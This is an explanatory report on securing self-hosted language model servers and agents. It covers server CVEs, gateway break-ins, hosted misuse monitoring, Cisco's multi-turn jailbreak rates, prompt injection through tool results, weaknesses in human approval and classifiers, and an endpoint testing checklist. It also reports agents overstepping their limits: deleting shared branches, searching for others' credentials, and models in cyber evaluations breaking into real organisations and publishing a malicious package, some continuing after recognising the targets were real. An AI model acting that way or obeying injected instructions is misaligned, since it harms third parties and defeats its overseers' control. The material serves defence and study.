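llama.cpp has an optional component for this, the RPC server. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, describes a flaw in it that became public on 26 November 2026 (CVE-2026-137567). One machine can ask the RPC server to copy data into a tensor. If that tensor contained no elements, the server skipped the check that the data would fit, and the copy could overwrite memory used for something else. An attacker could use this to crash the server or run code on it.

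Build b12658, released two days before the disclosure, fixed the flaw. Earlier builds, back to b11450, are affected only if the owner has started the RPC server, which someone using a single computer doesn't need. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) found no public exploit at the time. But memory errors are a recurring problem in llama.cpp. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) reports that research at the DEF CON security conference in August had revealed ten vulnerabilities.

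The problem in vLLM and several related servers came from pickle, a data format that Python programs use to store and exchange objects. A pickle can contain instructions that run when a program loads it, so a server that loads pickles from strangers lets them run code. Meta's Llama Stack had this flaw in 2024 (CVE-2024-50050), and Meta replaced pickle with a safer format.

In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported the same pattern in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's server, and traced part of it to copied code. One SGLang file included a note that its code came from vLLM. Copying spreads a flaw quickly, but a fix in the original project doesn't reach the copies unless someone applies it there too. Copied code is better documented as a shared weakness than the common quantization format that worried SentinelLABS.

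The vLLM flaw in that group (CVE-2025-30165) affected only an older engine running across several machines, and vLLM had already made a newer engine the default, so the danger to an ordinary vLLM owner was smaller than the list of affected products suggests. A separate flaw (CVE-2025-62164) was easier to reach because it involved the public API. vLLM accepted prompts that the caller had already converted into numbers, and loaded them without proper checks. A malformed prompt could crash the server and possibly run code. Version 0.11.1 fixed this flaw.

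### Gateways that hold everyone's keys

A gateway can add the authentication that a model server lacks, but it stores the keys to its owner's paid accounts in one place, often alongside a database of the keys it has issued to users.

In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described how an intruder took over an exposed LiteLLM gateway, probably by combining two flaws. The first (CVE-2026-42271) was in a function for testing connections to tools through MCP. The gateway has to start some of these tools itself, and the test function, which required a login, would run a command supplied by the caller.

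The second flaw (CVE-2026-48710) was in Starlette, a web framework that did not check the Host header properly. In some setups, this let a request bypass LiteLLM's login, and someone without a key could then run commands with the gateway's privileges.

Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder entered through the exposed gateway, but describes the evidence only as consistent with these two flaws. The account covers one LiteLLM break-in, so it doesn't show how common such attacks are. It is much stronger evidence of what an intruder can get from a gateway, because the program's environment contained provider keys, the gateway's master key and the database login, which the intruder used to copy more keys.

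Microsoft recommends treating gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", which means giving them the same protection as an organisation's most sensitive systems. It also advises keeping provider keys in a separate secrets manager. That would keep the keys out of the program's environment, but the gateway still has to fetch them, so an intruder who controls the gateway may be able to fetch them too. Spending limits and narrow database permissions reduce the loss even if an intruder gets the keys.

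Replacing stolen keys too early can expose the new ones as well. In another case that Microsoft investigated, an intruder altered RAGFlow, a document-search application, so that it copied each new provider key as someone entered it. The owner of a compromised server has to clean or rebuild it before giving it new keys.

Owners may have very little time to update a gateway. According to SC Media, attackers exploited another LiteLLM flaw, an SQL injection, within 36 hours of its disclosure in April 2026. In an SQL injection, a database treats text from a request as part of a command. Clark, of Sysdig, contrasts the 36 hours with an average of 23 days in 2025 and attributes the change to AI. Comparing one fast case with a yearly average gives only weak evidence of a trend, but the case shows that a weekly update schedule can be too slow for an exposed gateway.

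Updating immediately also carries a risk. In March 2026, attackers distributed a malicious LiteLLM package that collected credentials, and people who install each release as soon as it comes out are the most likely to receive such a package. Keeping the gateway off the public internet gives its owner time to check a release before installing it.

Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz later found a way around LiteLLM's login, a way to run code with full administrator rights, and a separate route to cloud credentials. Nearly one in ten public LiteLLM servers also still accepted the default key, so intruders could enter them without exploiting a software flaw. Wiz's decoys recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM over 90 days, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*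 (2026). In October, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another set of flaws that users needed to fix immediately.

Whether a gateway is worth this risk depends on what it would hold. Someone who runs only local models can put a simple proxy with a login in front of Ollama, and an intruder who breaks into the proxy will find no provider keys. A company with paid accounts can use a gateway to limit or cancel each user's access in one place, instead of leaving copies of its main keys on many staff computers. It then has to protect the gateway as carefully as the accounts behind it.

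## What goes wrong when nobody reviews the turns

A model server can be fully updated and closed to outsiders and still cause harm. An authorised user may ask the model for something harmful, or an honest user may give an agent a long task and find out too late that it went wrong. Companies that host models look for misuse and have built some protection against agent errors. Someone who downloads a model has neither safeguard unless they set up their own.

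### What a hosting company does with its traffic

When someone uses a model through a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the company can examine every request and reply. It runs classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise signs of misuse, and it can limit how much each account sends. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators review suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts. They then use what they learned to improve the classifiers, and sometimes share it with governments and other companies.

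An investigation can also begin outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led to a group of ChatGPT accounts promoting a supposed think tank in Israel. If the operators had used a local model, the posts would still have been public, but OpenAI would have had no accounts to find or ban.

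Most of these measures depend on the requests passing through the company's computers, so they stop working once someone downloads the weights (the model's parameters).

| What a hosting company provides | What is left after someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Training that makes the model refuse some requests | The training comes with the model, but users can weaken it with prompts or remove it by retraining |
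| Classifiers that check requests and replies | Nothing, unless the owner runs some |
| Limits on each account | Nothing, unless the owner adds a gateway that sets them |
| Investigators who can compare many accounts | Nothing, because the developer never receives the requests |
| Bans | Nothing, because the developer can't switch off a copy |
| Better safeguards after each case of misuse | Only what the developer puts into later models, and only for people who download them |

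An honest person working alone loses little without a hosting company's investigators and bans, because those measures exist to stop people with bad intentions. A malicious user's targets lose more. The honest user does lose some protection when using agents, because a hosting company can also check what an agent reads for hostile instructions.

### Whether attackers choose models that nobody monitors

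In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a ChatGPT user connected with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert operation against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The status reports described a much larger effort that used hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed models. CyberScoop names DeepSeek as one of these models and thinks the group probably used a model other than ChatGPT to prepare the operation against the prime minister.

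The refusal therefore seems to have hindered the group little. OpenAI apparently learned what happened next only because the user kept using its service to edit paperwork. If the group had also done its editing on a local model, no AI company would have known about the plan.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned more broadly on 24 November 2026, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, of "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency linked the lower cost of these attacks to the spread of ready-made attack agents "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency added that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, that their tools were noisy and easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything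 it had seen.

This is good evidence that open models are part of the problem, but it doesn't show how large a part. Resellers' customers typically use commercial models through other people's accounts, and the NCSC didn't estimate how many attackers took each route.

Open-weight models are capable enough for much of this work. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 performed competitively on structured security tasks with leading closed models released only one to two months earlier. It was worse than they were at finding and exploiting new flaws. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected capable open models to make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence.

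A program called PromptLock showed how malware could use such a model. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files for money. PromptLock sent prompts to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through Ollama's API and ran the scripts that the model wrote. OpenAI could not see the prompts. Researchers at New York University then explained that PromptLock was their prototype, so it is evidence that the method can work, not that criminals were using it.

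Criminals don't always use the local models they advertise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports on Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit whose sellers promised a private, self-hosted AI. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. Its buyers may have believed that no company could see their requests, although at least one could.

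Hosting companies' reports can't show which kind of model attackers prefer. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and about two thirds of them had used AI to write malware. But Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched.

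### The case for having no outside monitor

A company that looks for misuse has to be able to read its customers' conversations. When Anthropic published its account of an espionage campaign in November 2025, mbgsec (2025) asked, "So Anthropic can just decide to read your stuff?" mbgsec also objected to Anthropic's habit of describing people who get around its safeguards as malicious.

The objection is strongest for people with a duty of secrecy, such as a lawyer with client files or a journalist protecting a source. A security researcher may also need to discuss attacks that a hosting company's classifiers would block. SentinelLABS worries about unmonitored servers but still credits open-weight models with enabling research and kinds of deployment that hosted services can't match. Privacy and monitoring also conflict less than the objection suggests, because an owner can run automated checks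 on the same machine as the model without sending anything to an outside company.

Hosted monitoring also misses serious misuse, sometimes for weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, probably affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole companies' API keys during break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another operator, whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used Claude to find targets, send deceptive emails and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. That operator's plans and attacks involved more than 20 organisations.

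These cases show that a hosting company often acts after the damage has begun. It could still cut off the accounts and use its records to identify the victims. If the account holders had used a private server without logs, investigators would have had to find the server first, and might have found nothing on it.

### Harm spread over several turns

Suppose a company's staff use a local model, and an automated check examines each message on its own. Someone asks how a supplier usually words its invoices, then who in a finance department normally approves payments. They next ask for a polite reminder about an overdue bill, and finally for an added sentence saying that the supplier has changed its bank account. Each message could come from an honest accountant, but together they produce a fraudulent payment request.

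A check on single turns can't detect harm that comes from combining them. A check that reads the whole conversation is more likely to detect it, and the server normally has the whole conversation because the client resends it with each request. A determined user can still divide the work between separate conversations, or change the history, since a local server accepts any earlier replies the client sends as the model's.

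*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much easier it is to get harmful output from open-weight models over several turns than with a single prompt. The Cisco team sent each of eight models 1,024 single prompts, drawn at random from a private collection of attacks. They also used another model to attack the eight in conversations that averaged five to ten turns, changing its approach according to their answers. These conversations covered 96 harmful aims and used five strategies, such as gradual escalation, role-play, and splitting a request into harmless parts.

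The third column of the table is a calculation for comparison and was not part of Cisco's study. It gives the chance of at least one success in seven attempts, if each attempt succeeds at the single-turn rate and doesn't affect the others.

| Model | One turn | Seven separate attempts (calculated) | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 82% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.7% | 72% | 87.0% |
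| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 61% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 75% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 37% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 42% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 37% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.3% | 69% | 25.9% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the models can't keep up their defences over a long conversation. That may be right, but a conversation also gives the attacker more attempts. For most of the models, seven separate attempts would account for much of the gap in success rates between single prompts and conversations. For seven of the eight models, the success rate in conversations was 3 to 25 percentage points above the calculated rate for seven separate attempts, which is some evidence that the conversation itself helps the attacker. The comparison is rough because the single prompts and the conversations had different aims.

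The study's summary also describes conversations as two to ten times as successful as single prompts, but the ratios in its results range from 1.7 for Gemma to 8.5 for Phi-4.

The exact rates may be unreliable. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by 2025, both conducted the attacks and judged whether they had worked, and Cisco warns that its judgements may include false positives and false negatives. The number of attempts is also unclear. The study mentions 499 conversations across all the models, which would be about a dozen for each model and strategy, but one of the published rates, 94.78%, is possible only with at least 115 attempts.

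Gemma's good result may have less to do with safety training than Cisco suggests. The model had one billion parameters, far fewer than the others, and a model that struggles to follow a long conversation may also fail to produce the harmful answer at the end of it. Chang and colleagues list the effect of model size as a topic for further research.

In Cisco's follow-up, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models, all of them closed. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time with a single prompt and 7.9% to 88.3% of the time over several turns. With more turns, the success rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4. It fell for three Amazon models, including Nova Lite, where it dropped from about 64% to 29%. Testing only single prompts can therefore make a model look either safer or weaker than it is.

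In the follow-up, Conley and Chang switched on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, so that the model works through a problem before it answers, and the rate over several turns fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. They didn't test whether the same change would help a local model. Still, people who run local servers choose such settings themselves, usually for speed, and may not realise that the settings can affect safety this much.

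All these rates measure what happens when someone deliberately attacks the model, so they matter most to an owner who gives access to staff, students or customers. An owner who is the server's only user has no other users to defend against, and agents are the greater danger for them.

### How an agent goes wrong on its own user's task

At each step of an agent's task, the model requests an action, the client carries it out, and the client sends the result back to the model. With per-turn review, a person must approve each action first. If the user has switched review off, only the client's own rules can stop a bad action.

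Prompt injection usually enters through the result of a tool call, which may contain text that a stranger wrote, such as a web page, an email or a file from a downloaded project. The model receives this text and the user's instructions as one long sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to prioritize the user's part, but nothing in the sequence forces it to. If a project file contains an instruction for agents to send the project's password file to some address "for validation", the model may request that upload next, even though the user asked only for a summary.

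A loopback address and a firewall don't prevent this, because the agent fetches the hostile text itself and no outsider has to connect to the server. Images can carry instructions too, and SentinelLABS found models that accept images on 22% of the exposed hosts it studied.

An agent can also do damage without being attacked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes honest mistakes from overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the task but goes further than its user would allow. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project). The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent met a login error and began searching the computer for credentials that may have belonged to other people or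 to a different task.

Anthropic also lists a model with harmful goals of its own, though it was not seeing this in practice when it wrote that article. Later tests of agents given freedom to act were less reassuring. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute ran one security challenge 122 times in July, using several models, and in ten of the runs the agent acted against real targets on the internet. The evaluation behind Anthropic's concern involved Claude Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately provided. A local agent also often has internet access and no outside safeguards, though it usually runs a far weaker model.

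The 2026 measurements of prompt injection in coding agents come from hosted models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired. Trajectory Labs built 72 situations in which an agent encountered hostile instructions while doing a task, and ran each one ten times.

| Agent and settings | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
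| Claude Code with three recent Claude models, automated check on | 0% |
| Claude Code with recent Claude models, no check | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, automated check on | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, no check | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, which is impressive, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% if all the attempts were independent. Ten attempts at the same situation are not really independent, and counting only the 72 situations raises that limit to about 4%. Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem, but he had predicted a disaster with coding agents for 2026.

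Owners of local models can't assume these rates apply to their models. Anthropic's protection includes a check on its own servers that scans web pages, files and other tool results for hostile instructions. If someone runs Claude Code with a model in Ollama, the tool results never reach those servers. The local model may also have had much less training in resisting such instructions. Cisco's single-turn rates of 6% to 22% are for open-weight models, but the attacker in those tests wrote to the model directly. Chang and colleagues leave agents that use tools for future work.

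### How small risks add up

An agent that rarely makes a harmful request can still be likely to make one during a long task. Suppose the chance at each step is p, and that no step affects another. The chance of getting through one step safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n steps safely is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one harmful action is therefore:

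1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a harmful request at each step, the chance that it makes at least one is about 1% over 10 steps, 10% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. The agent that someone tried to run on Zenity Labs' decoy was required to take 2,000 steps, which would raise the chance to about 86%. To keep the risk at 1% for a task of that length, an agent could make a harmful request only about once in 200,000 steps.

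The 0.1% is an invented figure, and real steps affect each other. Each request includes the earlier history, so a mistake or a hostile instruction from step 50 is still there at step 500. Harmful actions therefore tend to cluster. Suppose nine tasks in ten are safe, and the tenth contains a poisoned file that makes each step harmful 1% of the time. The average is still 0.1% per step, but only one task in ten can go wrong, so the chance of harm in a task of 2,000 steps is about 10% instead of 86%. The tasks that go wrong have about 20 harmful actions each, so the average across all tasks is two in both cases.

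The UK institute's test is weak evidence of such clustering. Its agents took 19 actions against real targets in ten of the 122 runs. If the actions had been spread at random, they would have fallen in about 18 runs. However, the institute used several models, and a few models more prone to such actions could produce the same pattern. Several of the actions may also have been parts of one attack.

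Dependence between steps can also raise the share of tasks that go wrong above 86%. If an agent made exactly two harmful requests in every 2,000-step task, the average would still be 0.1% per step, but every task would go wrong. The formula is a reasonable starting point when nothing is known about how the steps are connected, but the 86% is only an estimate. To measure the actual rate, an owner has to run whole tasks and count how many go wrong.

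Many errors can also be fixed. An agent that breaks a program may repair it after a test fails. If 95% of harmful actions are recoverable, only one step in 20,000 does lasting harm, and the chance of lasting harm over 2,000 steps falls to about 10%. But someone or something has to notice the error while it can still be fixed. An agent can restore a deleted file if there is a backup, but a password it has posted on a public website can't be made secret again, so the owner has to replace it.

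### Why approving everything doesn't solve the problem

Requiring a person to approve every action may not fix this, because people approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's engineers first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%.

Most of a coding agent's requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to plans. But someone may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

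In a controlled study, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for coding sessions and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

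The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than developers who are, so real users may do somewhat better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it wants customers to let its agents work longer without interruption. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss, and the decline over a session is consistent with people no longer reading.

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission requests or stopped requiring approval for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off.

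The study's results can be put into the formula, still with the invented risk of one harmful request in a thousand steps:

| Who checks each of 2,000 steps | Harmful requests stopped | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 86% |
| A person who has already answered 50 requests | About 5% | 85% |
| A person, on the study's average | 13.6% | 82% |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | 20% |

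A person who approves 2,000 steps at ten seconds each spends five and a half hours and, at the study's rates, hardly reduces the risk. Someone who reads each request carefully could reduce it much more, but few people can keep that up for hours.

### Reviewing every step, risky steps or the finished work

A more practical method is to let harmless actions through and review only the risky ones. Anthropic's auto mode lets the model read files, search, and make changes inside the project folder, which the user can undo with version control, without a check. A classifier checks the remaining actions, such as shell commands and connections to websites. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

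The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. A hostile web page therefore can't send instructions to the classifier directly, and the agent can't use explanations to win its approval. The classifier also evaluates connected actions together. If an agent writes a program to a file and later runs the file, the classifier evaluates what the program does.

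In Anthropic's engineering tests, this kind of check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, or about eight in every 2,000.

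Someone with a local agent can make the same division between harmless and risky requests without Anthropic's classifier, and answer the risky ones themselves. That helps only if the risky requests are few enough to read and the rule for what counts as harmless is narrow. Permission to run any Python program, for example, amounts to permission to do anything, because the agent can write the program itself. Anthropic suspends such broad permissions while auto mode is on.

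Reviewing the finished work takes the least time, and because the reviewer sees the combined effect of the steps, it can reveal problems that checking each step alone would miss. For a program or a draft report, comparing the result with the earlier version may be enough. But the review comes too late to prevent actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a database. The reviewer also needs a record of what the agent did, because they can't tell from a tidy result whether the agent uploaded a password along the way.

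| Method | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Short tasks with serious consequences | People soon stop reading |
| Approve risky steps only | Long tasks where the client can recognise dangerous actions | Someone or something has to decide correctly which actions are risky |
| Review afterwards | Work that the user can undo | Too late for irreversible actions |

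A developer who wants an agent to work overnight could combine these methods by letting it edit a copy of the project freely, making the client refuse anything that deletes or sends data outside that copy, and reading the changes in the morning before using them. For important changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

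## How to test an endpoint you are responsible for

An owner can check most of a model server in an afternoon with a phone, a second computer and a list of addresses. Testing how the model behaves takes longer, and it can harm other people if the test environment isn't isolated first. The steps below start with getting permission and end with testing attack prompts.

| Step | What the owner checks | What a pass looks like | What a pass doesn't prove |
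|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who has to agree, and to what | A written scope covers every target and method | That the law in another country allows the test |
| Inventory | Every model server, proxy and tunnel | Each one has a known owner and purpose | That nobody will start another one tomorrow |
| Reachability | Connections from outside, over IPv4 and IPv6 | Only the intended addresses answer | That web pages and nearby machines can't get in |
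| Login | Every route, with no key and with a wrong key | Each private route refuses | That nobody has stolen a valid key |
| Version | The release that is actually running | It has no known serious flaw | That it has no undiscovered flaw |
| Outgoing connections | Where the server can connect | Only approved destinations work | That the approved destinations are safe |
| Models | Names, digests and templates | Every entry matches one the owner installed | That no stranger has used the server |
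| Isolation | What the test environment can reach | Nothing except the model under test | That the isolation software has no flaw |
| Behaviour | Replies and actions under attack | The failure rate is below a limit set beforehand | That other attacks would fail too |

### Permission and its limits

The person responsible for an endpoint may need other people's agreement before testing it. A hosting company may restrict scans of rented machines, and a server used by staff may hold their conversations. A written scope should list the addresses, the dates, the permitted kinds of request, who can stop the test and what happens to any private data the tester sees. Home internet addresses change, and an old one may now belong to a stranger, so the tester should look up the current address just before starting.

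Researchers who measure exposure test strangers' servers without asking, some more intrusively than others. Censys sent questions about purpose and prompt to every model listed on about 10,600 servers, and 1,122 servers answered both questions. Some replies appeared to repeat a server's hidden instructions, which Censys acknowledged could help an attacker. Rapid7 read only the model lists and, as Cornelißen reports, sent no requests to the models, so it couldn't tell how many servers were signed in to Ollama's cloud. Finding out would have required using other people's accounts.

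Censys's prompts gave better evidence that the models worked, but each one used the owner's hardware and could force the server to load a model. Rapid7's more limited method is easier to defend because a model list is enough to show that a server answers without a login. It is also better for anyone who only wants to warn owners.

Some requests could do much more damage than a short prompt. To probe strangers' services, Hou and colleagues collected 158 documented routes, including some that delete models, upload files and control programming sessions.

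A missing login doesn't give anyone permission to access a server, and the law varies by country. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make a computer perform any function in order to gain access to a program or data when the person knows the access is unauthorised, even if they didn't have to get past a password. Section 202a of Germany's criminal code, by contrast, covers access gained by overcoming a protection, so an offence is harder to argue when a server has none. In the United States, a 2022 Justice Department policy tells federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but it doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a private lawsuit.

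A model server, its owner and the tester can each be in a different country, which can make it unclear whose laws apply. People avoid this uncertainty if they test only the servers they are responsible for, as Cornelißen advises. Finding a stranger's open server is a reason to contact its owner or hosting company rather than test it further.

### Finding every instance

Owners need to find forgotten servers before they can test them. Cornelißen mentions rented machines that someone set up "just for testing", and these are easy to miss because they appear on an invoice and not on the office network. Useful places to look include cloud bills, domain names, security certificates, container lists and accounts with tunnel companies.

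On each machine, the operating system can list every program that accepts connections and the port it uses. This works better than scanning a few well-known ports, because people move servers to other ports and run several at once. The usual ports are still a helpful starting point. The lists in Xie and colleagues and in Hou and colleagues include 11434 for Ollama, 8000 for vLLM, 8080 for llama.cpp, 1234 for LM Studio and 1337 for the desktop program Jan.

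A model server may also open ports that its owner never chose. vLLM's *Security* warns that PyTorch, the software vLLM uses to coordinate its work, can accept connections on all of a machine's network addresses, even when the whole model runs on one computer. An inventory that records only port 8000 would miss such ports. The inventory should also include the model server behind each chat interface, because the interface's login page does not protect the server if outsiders can connect to it directly.

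### Testing from another network

The reachability test has to start outside the owner's network. Cornelißen suggests using a phone's mobile connection, with any VPN turned off, to request Ollama's model list from the server's public address. A reply with a `models` field means the API is open, even if the list is empty.

A timeout is weaker evidence, because the server may have been switched off or the mobile network may have blocked the request. The tester can rule out the first by sending the same request from the server itself at the same time, and the second by using the phone to reach another service they know is open on a similar port.

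IPv6 needs its own test. Many home networks share one IPv4 address among all their devices, and the router drops incoming connections unless someone has set up forwarding. With IPv6, each device can have its own public address, so a firewall rule has to block incoming connections instead. The tester's connection must also support IPv6, or every request will fail and the server will look closed. The tester can check this quickly by opening a website available only over IPv6.

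The tester should then try every domain name, proxy and tunnel in the inventory. A server that times out at its IP address may still be reachable through a tunnel's web address.

Two further checks cover attacks that don't come directly from the internet. The first is to repeat the request from another computer on the same local network. According to Cornelißen, Docker versions before 28.0.0 could let neighbouring machines reach a port published only on the loopback address. The second tests Ollama's protection against malicious web pages that use DNS rebinding. On the server, the tester sends Ollama a local request whose Host header contains a made-up public domain. Ollama should refuse it. If it returns the model list, the protection is off. This is a quick way to test container setups, where the listening address inside the container may have disabled the protection.

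### Testing every route without a login

If one route refuses a request that has no key, other routes may still accept it. For example, vLLM's `--api-key` setting protects only the routes whose paths begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`.

| Part of vLLM | Needs the key? | What a caller without it can do |
|---|---|---|
| `/v1/chat/completions` and other routes under the four prefixes | Yes | Nothing |
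| `/invocations` | No | Run the model, as through `/v1` |
| `/score`, `/rerank`, `/classify`, `/pooling` | No | Use the model for ranking, sorting and similar jobs |
| `/pause`, `/abort_requests` | No | Stop the server's work |
| `/update_weights` | No | Possibly change the model's parameters |
| `/version`, `/load` | No | Read the release and how busy the server is |
| The gRPC port, if the owner has enabled it | No | Run the model or pause it |

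Some of these routes exist only for certain models or settings. The most important one for an ordinary owner is `/invocations`, which exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker and lets a stranger generate text without the key. An owner who tests only the chat route would see a refusal and wrongly conclude that the server was closed.

The list of protected routes also changes between versions. According to vLLM's documentation for another version, the key covers only `/v1`. The tester therefore needs the documentation for the running release and should repeat the test after each update. A vLLM plugin can also add routes or silently replace a standard one. The documentation recommends inspecting the server's actual list of routes after it starts.

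According to Red Hat's *Chapter 12. Configuring API key authentication*, a request without a key should return a 401 error, and one with an invalid key should return a 403. Other errors are easy to mistake for a refusal. A 400 or 422 usually means that the server read the request and found its contents invalid, so the request had already passed any login check. A 405 means that the tester used the wrong type of request, so it doesn't show whether the right type would work.

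A tester can check some dangerous routes without causing damage. For example, if the tester asks Ollama to delete a model with an invented name, a "model not found" error means that strangers can reach the delete function. A request to pause vLLM has no harmless version, so it belongs on a spare copy of the server. The collection of 158 routes can serve as a checklist for other software. Its largest groups handle images and audio (32 routes), model management (28), and text and chat (23), so testing only chat would miss most of the list.

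Limits on a single request need a test too. A caller can ask vLLM for multiple answers to one prompt, up to 16,384 by default. vLLM suggests a limit such as 64 or 128 for public servers. If the owner sets 64, a request for 65 answers should fail at once.

A server that passes all of this can still admit someone with a stolen key, and Red Hat itself describes keys as basic protection.

### Version, outgoing connections and unexplained models

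The tester first queries the running server for its version, because the owner may have installed an update without restarting the server, or downloaded a new container image while the old container kept running. The tester then compares that version with the published list of flaws, bearing in mind that a fix can appear months before the warning about the flaw, as it did with Bleeding Llama.

To test outgoing connections, the tester asks the server to fetch something from a second machine that logs incoming connections, then checks that log. The server's reply isn't enough, because a server can contact an address and still report an error. The tester can ask Ollama for a model from an unapproved registry, or give a vLLM server that accepts images the web address of a picture. vLLM can restrict pictures to approved domains, but an approved site might redirect the request elsewhere, so the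 test should include a redirect. The tester should also try internal destinations, such as the metadata service on a rented cloud machine.

vLLM also has an optional tool that runs Python code written by the model. The code runs inside a Docker container, but by default the container isn't cut off from the network. It may reach the owner's other machines, and a prompt injection could influence what the code does. The tester can find out by trying to open those connections from inside the container.

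The tester should compare the list of installed models with what the owner's team remembers installing. Warning signs include the kinds of trace that Rapid7 found and, according to Cornelißen, names containing words such as "probe" or "pwn". The tester shouldn't run an unknown model or visit an address that appears in its name. For a familiar model, the tester should also compare the digest and template with those of a clean copy downloaded on another machine.

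An unexplained entry is much stronger evidence of an intrusion than a clean list is of safety, because intruders can delete their entries. Cornelißen reports that Rapid7 recommends treating a server with such an entry as compromised. He advises saving the list, the logs and, if possible, the disk before deleting anything.

### Sealing the test environment

An attack prompt can make a model with tools act on anything it can reach. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the tests as simulations with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

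All four incidents happened in exercises built by an outside partner, the security company Irregular. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

| Model | What happened | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Its attempt to abort failed |
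| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of real data | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the public Python software registry, and 15 systems installed it | No |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, after it concluded that the target was real |

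The Mythos 5 package was online for about an hour. One of the systems that installed it belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models in the first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and endpoints without a login. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the attacks.

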